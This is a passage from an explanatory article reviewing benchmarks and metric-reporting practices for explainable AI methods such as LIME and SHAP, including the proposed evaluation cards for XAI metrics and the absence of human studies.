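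Klein and colleagues keep the properties separate and report how much the metrics disagree, which avoids the worst of this problem. But each mean covers up to 11 metrics that measure different things, and several of them delete or insert pixels in similar ways, so that approach counts more than once. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The explainer in 17th place could be almost as good as the one in first, or all 17 could be poor. LATEC has no random explainer to compare them with.

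OpenXAI tests LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based explainers, along with a random baseline, on eight tabular datasets and 16 trained models, and has public leaderboards. Its 11 metrics cover faithfulness, stability and fairness, meaning that explanations are equally good for different groups of people. A bank could use the fairness metrics to check whether explanations for a minority of applicants are less faithful than those for the majority. The models are all neural networks or logistic regressions, so the results may not apply to tree ensembles.

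A more recent benchmark, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), compared LIME with Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which removes features one at a time. LIME's explanations varied a lot and had low faithfulness, though the researchers limit this conclusion to the kernel settings they tested. Kernel SHAP was the least robust overall, but feature ablation had worse extreme cases. More accurate models sometimes had less stable explanations.

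*AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces a new explainer and a benchmark that uses LIME with 1,000 samples as a baseline. The benchmark converts all weights to absolute values that add up to 1. This puts the explainers on the same scale, but an explainer could get every sign wrong without lowering its score.

### A card for each metric

Readers can learn such details only if authors report them. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviewed eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found that researchers don't agree on what to call metrics or the properties they measure. One of the surveys identified close to a hundred metrics. Some papers used the same name for different calculations, and others used different names for the same property.

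The benchmarks above have this problem too. In XAI-Bench, "faithfulness" is a single formula, while in LATEC it is a property measured by 11 metrics. Carmichael and Scheirer call an explainer "plausible" if it predicts the model's output accurately, which is closer to local fidelity than to the usual meaning of plausibility. Liu and colleagues write that their monotonicity metric counts the cases where a feature changes the output more than the next one does, but their printed formula counts the opposite cases.

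Gipiškis and Kurasova also list five recurring problems with how researchers report metrics:

- Authors don't say which property a new metric measures.
- They report results without the conditions under which they hold.
- They rarely test how sensitive the metric is to its own settings.
- They seldom acknowledge or interpret disagreements with other metrics.
- They often provide no code.

Their remedy is a one-page card that authors would publish with any new metric, modelled on the cards used to document machine learning models. It has 12 fields in four sections: identity, scope, validation, and relationships and limitations. The most unusual field is gaming risk, where authors explain how an explainer could score well without being any better.

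This shortened card for the causal local explanation metric from the MAPLE paper uses results described earlier:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Causal local explanation metric, also called neighborhood-fidelity |
| Property | Faithfulness, measured through local fidelity |
| Grounding level | Functionally grounded, with no human participants |
| Context | Explanations of single predictions on standardised tabular data |
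| Assumptions | Users care about changes of about σ, and random changes to the features produce realistic inputs |
| Validation evidence | The winner changed on Communities and Music between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.25 |
| Gaming risk | At small σ, a constant equal to the model's prediction can score well. Using more features is free |
| Known failure case | At σ = 0.1, a count such as missed payments changes by an impossible fraction |
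| Related metrics | Nearly the same scores as point-fidelity at σ = 0.1 in most tests |
| Limitation | Does not measure whether people can read or use the explanation |

If the MAPLE paper had included this card, readers would have known to ask for a constant baseline and a wider range of σ. But authors fill in the card themselves, so it will omit any weakness in their metric that they have missed.

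The template also lacks a field for the formula or for whether a high score is good. Gipiškis and Kurasova's own example, a card for deletion AUC, shows the problem. Deletion AUC is the area under the curve of the model's confidence as the most important features are removed. Good explanations make confidence fall quickly, so the area should be small. But they write that someone gaming the metric would want a high score, which is backwards if "score" means the area.

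The card covers metrics but not the explainers they are used to compare, so it would not have shown that LATEC ran LIME with ten samples. A comparison needs a second record with the software version, settings, random seeds and number of queries for each explainer. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that workshops adopt the card first and that reviewers later check for it. They also acknowledge that the card doesn't establish whether one paper's "faithfulness" is the same as another's "fidelity".

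### Benchmarks without users

None of these benchmarks tested explanations on people. On the card, authors are asked to state whether a metric involves users, but they don't have to run a user study. Researchers have not established that metric scores predict what people understand, so a bank could choose the top explainer on every leaderboard and still find that its loan officers misread the charts.

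Liu and colleagues say that XAI-Bench is not a substitute for human studies. They recommend using synthetic data to find faults early, then testing the explainer with people on real data. This is sensible, because checking an explainer's weights on a simple formula costs far less than recruiting loan officers.

Known answers could also improve the human studies. The bank could train several models, each with a different planted fault, such as relying on the applicant's postcode. Loan officers would see explanations from LIME or a rival explainer and say what each model relied on, and researchers would score their answers against the planted faults. The husky experiment in the LIME paper had only one fault and no rival explainer. Testing several faults and explainers, along with some sound models, would show which explainer helps people find real problems.
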